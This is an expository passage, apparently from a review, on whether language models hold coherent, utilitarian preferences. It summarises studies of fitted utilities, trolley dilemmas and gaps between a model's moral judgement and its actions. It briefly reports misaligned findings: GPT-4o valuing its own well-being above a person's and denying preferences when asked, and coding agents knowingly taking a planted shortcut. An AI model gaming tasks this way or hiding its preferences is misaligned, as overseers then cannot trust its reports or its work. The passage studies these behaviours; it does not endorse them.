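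Each of these decisions has two actions and two costs, far fewer than the care robot would meet in a day. The scores measure coherence, not accuracy, so a model that was certain every ill person was asleep, and waited every time, would score perfectly. The results cover only small models, and Yamin and colleagues describe frontier models as imperfect but fairly coherent in earlier tests. The prompt also supplied the costs, so its writer had already decided whose losses counted.

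### Preferences that fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested what models prefer when nobody supplies the utilities. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them choose one from each pair. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AI systems gaining the right to own property. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, they presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each outcome.

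They then fitted a utility to every outcome. In their model the utility of outcome *x* varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the two variances add up to 1, the model chooses *x* 84% of the time. Utilities fitted to some of the choices can then predict others, and if the choices had no consistent order, the predictions would fail.

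The predictions improved as models became larger. Cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. Mazeika and colleagues also offered the models lotteries. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its prizes, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms require it to equal. This held even when the model had to supply the probabilities itself, for example when the lottery was one party's victory in an election and the prizes were victories by its possible candidates. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

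So these preferences have much of the structure of expected utility, but their content is not utilitarian. A utilitarian would count equal amounts of welfare equally, whoever has them. In OpenAI's GPT-4o, one life in Japan was worth roughly ten in the United States, so an agent acting on those utilities would save one person in Japan over nine Americans. GPT-4o also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny any such preference when asked directly.

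The shape of the curve is a further problem. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utility of saving N lives often fits

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

If a model also followed this curve under risk, it would be indifferent between saving 100 people for certain and a gamble with an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000, since ln 100 is halfway between ln 10 and ln 1,000. A utilitarian agent that values each life equally would prefer the gamble, because it saves 505 people on average.

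### Whether the preferences affect anything else

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the measurement with seven newer models and found the same coherence. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Zhou and Ackerman then asked whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly.

Zhou and Ackerman asked each model to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. They told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its piece won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. A panel of three language models, which could not see the outcomes, picked the better piece. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the quality could change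 at all.

| First prompt | Second prompt | Panel preferred the first |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Does not | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better, since they did when simply asked to, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred had no such effect. An agent that used its ranking of outcomes as a utility function should try harder when better work makes an outcome it ranks higher more likely.

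The models may, however, have treated the sponsor as fictional. The results for harmful outcomes are some evidence against this, because the models' work got worse when the text described harmful consequences. But Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the drop in quality may be a weak form of refusal.

This is consistent with the result about the paintings, because naming a painting to save is a choice between outcomes, while writing a better essay is a means to one. Zhou and Ackerman also cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. For an agent's designer, the measured utilities are therefore better evidence of what a model will recommend than of what it will work towards.

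The coherence may also depend on the form of the question. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether each of six models gave numerical answers about what things are worth that could all come from one utility function measured in dollars. Every model failed. The disagreements among a model's answers were often large compared with the price, and some reversed which of two offers came out ahead. The test used invented items and left out effects such as a buyer's limited budget. Still, a designer who asks a model to estimate the losses from a needless call and a missed illness might get figures that conflict with the model's choices between the two.

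### Utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas

Researchers often test for utilitarian judgement with the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path. An act utilitarian who counts only the deaths would sacrifice the one person in both versions. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that a reasoning model from OpenAI gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, and they asked whether better reasoning was making models utilitarian.

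*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the study with four OpenAI models released in 2024 and 2025, and varied the prompt. The original prompt names the dilemma and asks "Should I pull the lever?" Another version describes the situation in full. The table gives the share of answers in favour of sacrificing one person.

| | Lever, named | Lever, described | Push, named | Push, described |
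|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% | 94% | 5% | 43% |

GPT-4o's 14% came mostly from refusals and evasive answers, which disappeared when the prompt described the scene. Reasoning therefore made no clear difference to how utilitarian the answers were in the lever case. It did make a difference in the footbridge case, although the reasoning models often refused to answer or said no.

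Neither pattern shows a model adding up welfare. GPT-4o always approved of pulling the lever and never approved of the push, although the same number of lives was at stake, so its answers depended on something other than the total. GPT-4o mini answered yes to the lever even when the prompt swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". When Himmelreich sent GPT-4o the same prompt again nine days later, its share of utilitarian answers fell from 30% to 14%. He suspects that OpenAI had changed something in the systems around the model.

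He also doubts that a yes would show utilitarian reasoning, even if it were stable. In people, approval of such sacrifices can go with selfish or antisocial attitudes, which are the opposite of impartial concern for everyone. One of his prompts asks whether pulling the lever is permissible, and many people who reject utilitarianism would agree that it is, while an act utilitarian has to say that it is required.

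*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that groups of models are more utilitarian than single models, so a test of one model may not predict the judgement of several working together.

#### Contradictions within one moral theory

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested whether a model stays consistent when the prompt holds it to a single moral theory. They wrote four scenarios, such as dividing a library budget between busy and small branches. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the language of duties, consequences and character, for a total of 36. They gave these to three open models, translated the answers into formal logic, and looked for contradictions between answers to prompts of the same kind.

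Answers conflicted most often in a scenario about lying to a dying mother with dementia, where seven of the nine pairs (78%) conflicted with prompts about duty. With prompts about consequences, seven of the 36 pairs across all the scenarios conflicted (19%), though Nokhiz and colleagues give the average as 22%.

Correct utilitarian reasoning can produce some of these conflicts. In one utilitarian prompt for the library scenario, money for rural branches would do more good than money for the city. In another, dividing the funds evenly would reduce total library use. A consistent utilitarian should favour the rural branches under the first prompt and may well favour the busy ones under the second, because the consequences differ. Nokhiz and colleagues count Llama's two answers as a contradiction because one requires even distribution and the other allows an exception, but they suggest that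 such answers may follow the changing utilities in the prompts.

The clearer failure is in the reasons Llama gave. The prompts supplied utilitarian premises, but the model used other values to reach its conclusion. Its answer to the first prompt appeals to social justice and equal access, and its answer to the second mentions the utilitarian case and then recommends a more equitable approach. The percentages are rough because they come from only three small models, with three pairs of answers for each model and scenario.

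### From judgement to action

An agent that judges correctly must also act on its judgement. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) offers some evidence that language models do. The models it tested judged that fairness should come before loyalty but predicted that people would often put loyalty first. When asked for their own decisions, the models followed their judgement of what was right rather than their prediction.

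*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tests models on a series of healthcare decisions. The models judge how responsible patients are for their behaviour, then how far that behaviour caused the disease, and finally who should get treatment. Their final allocations do not always match their earlier judgements. Making them match would not necessarily make the allocations utilitarian, because a utilitarian would give past responsibility no weight in itself and would consider who stands to gain most from treatment.

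The coding agents that noticed a planted shortcut and took it anyway may be another example. A gap between judgement and action is hard to measure, because a question about what somebody else should do differs in several ways from a task the model has to carry out. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a careful method. The model first judges a situation in the third person, then faces the same situation as an agent, and the experimenters log which action it takes. Each scenario also has a version without the pressure to act badly, and further checks estimate how much of the gap comes from random variation or from the change of viewpoint alone. According to the paper's subtitle, post-training, the stage in which developers shape how a finished model behaves, determines whether models act on their own moral judgement. If so, two models that judge the care robot's choice the same way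 could still differ in whether they make the call.
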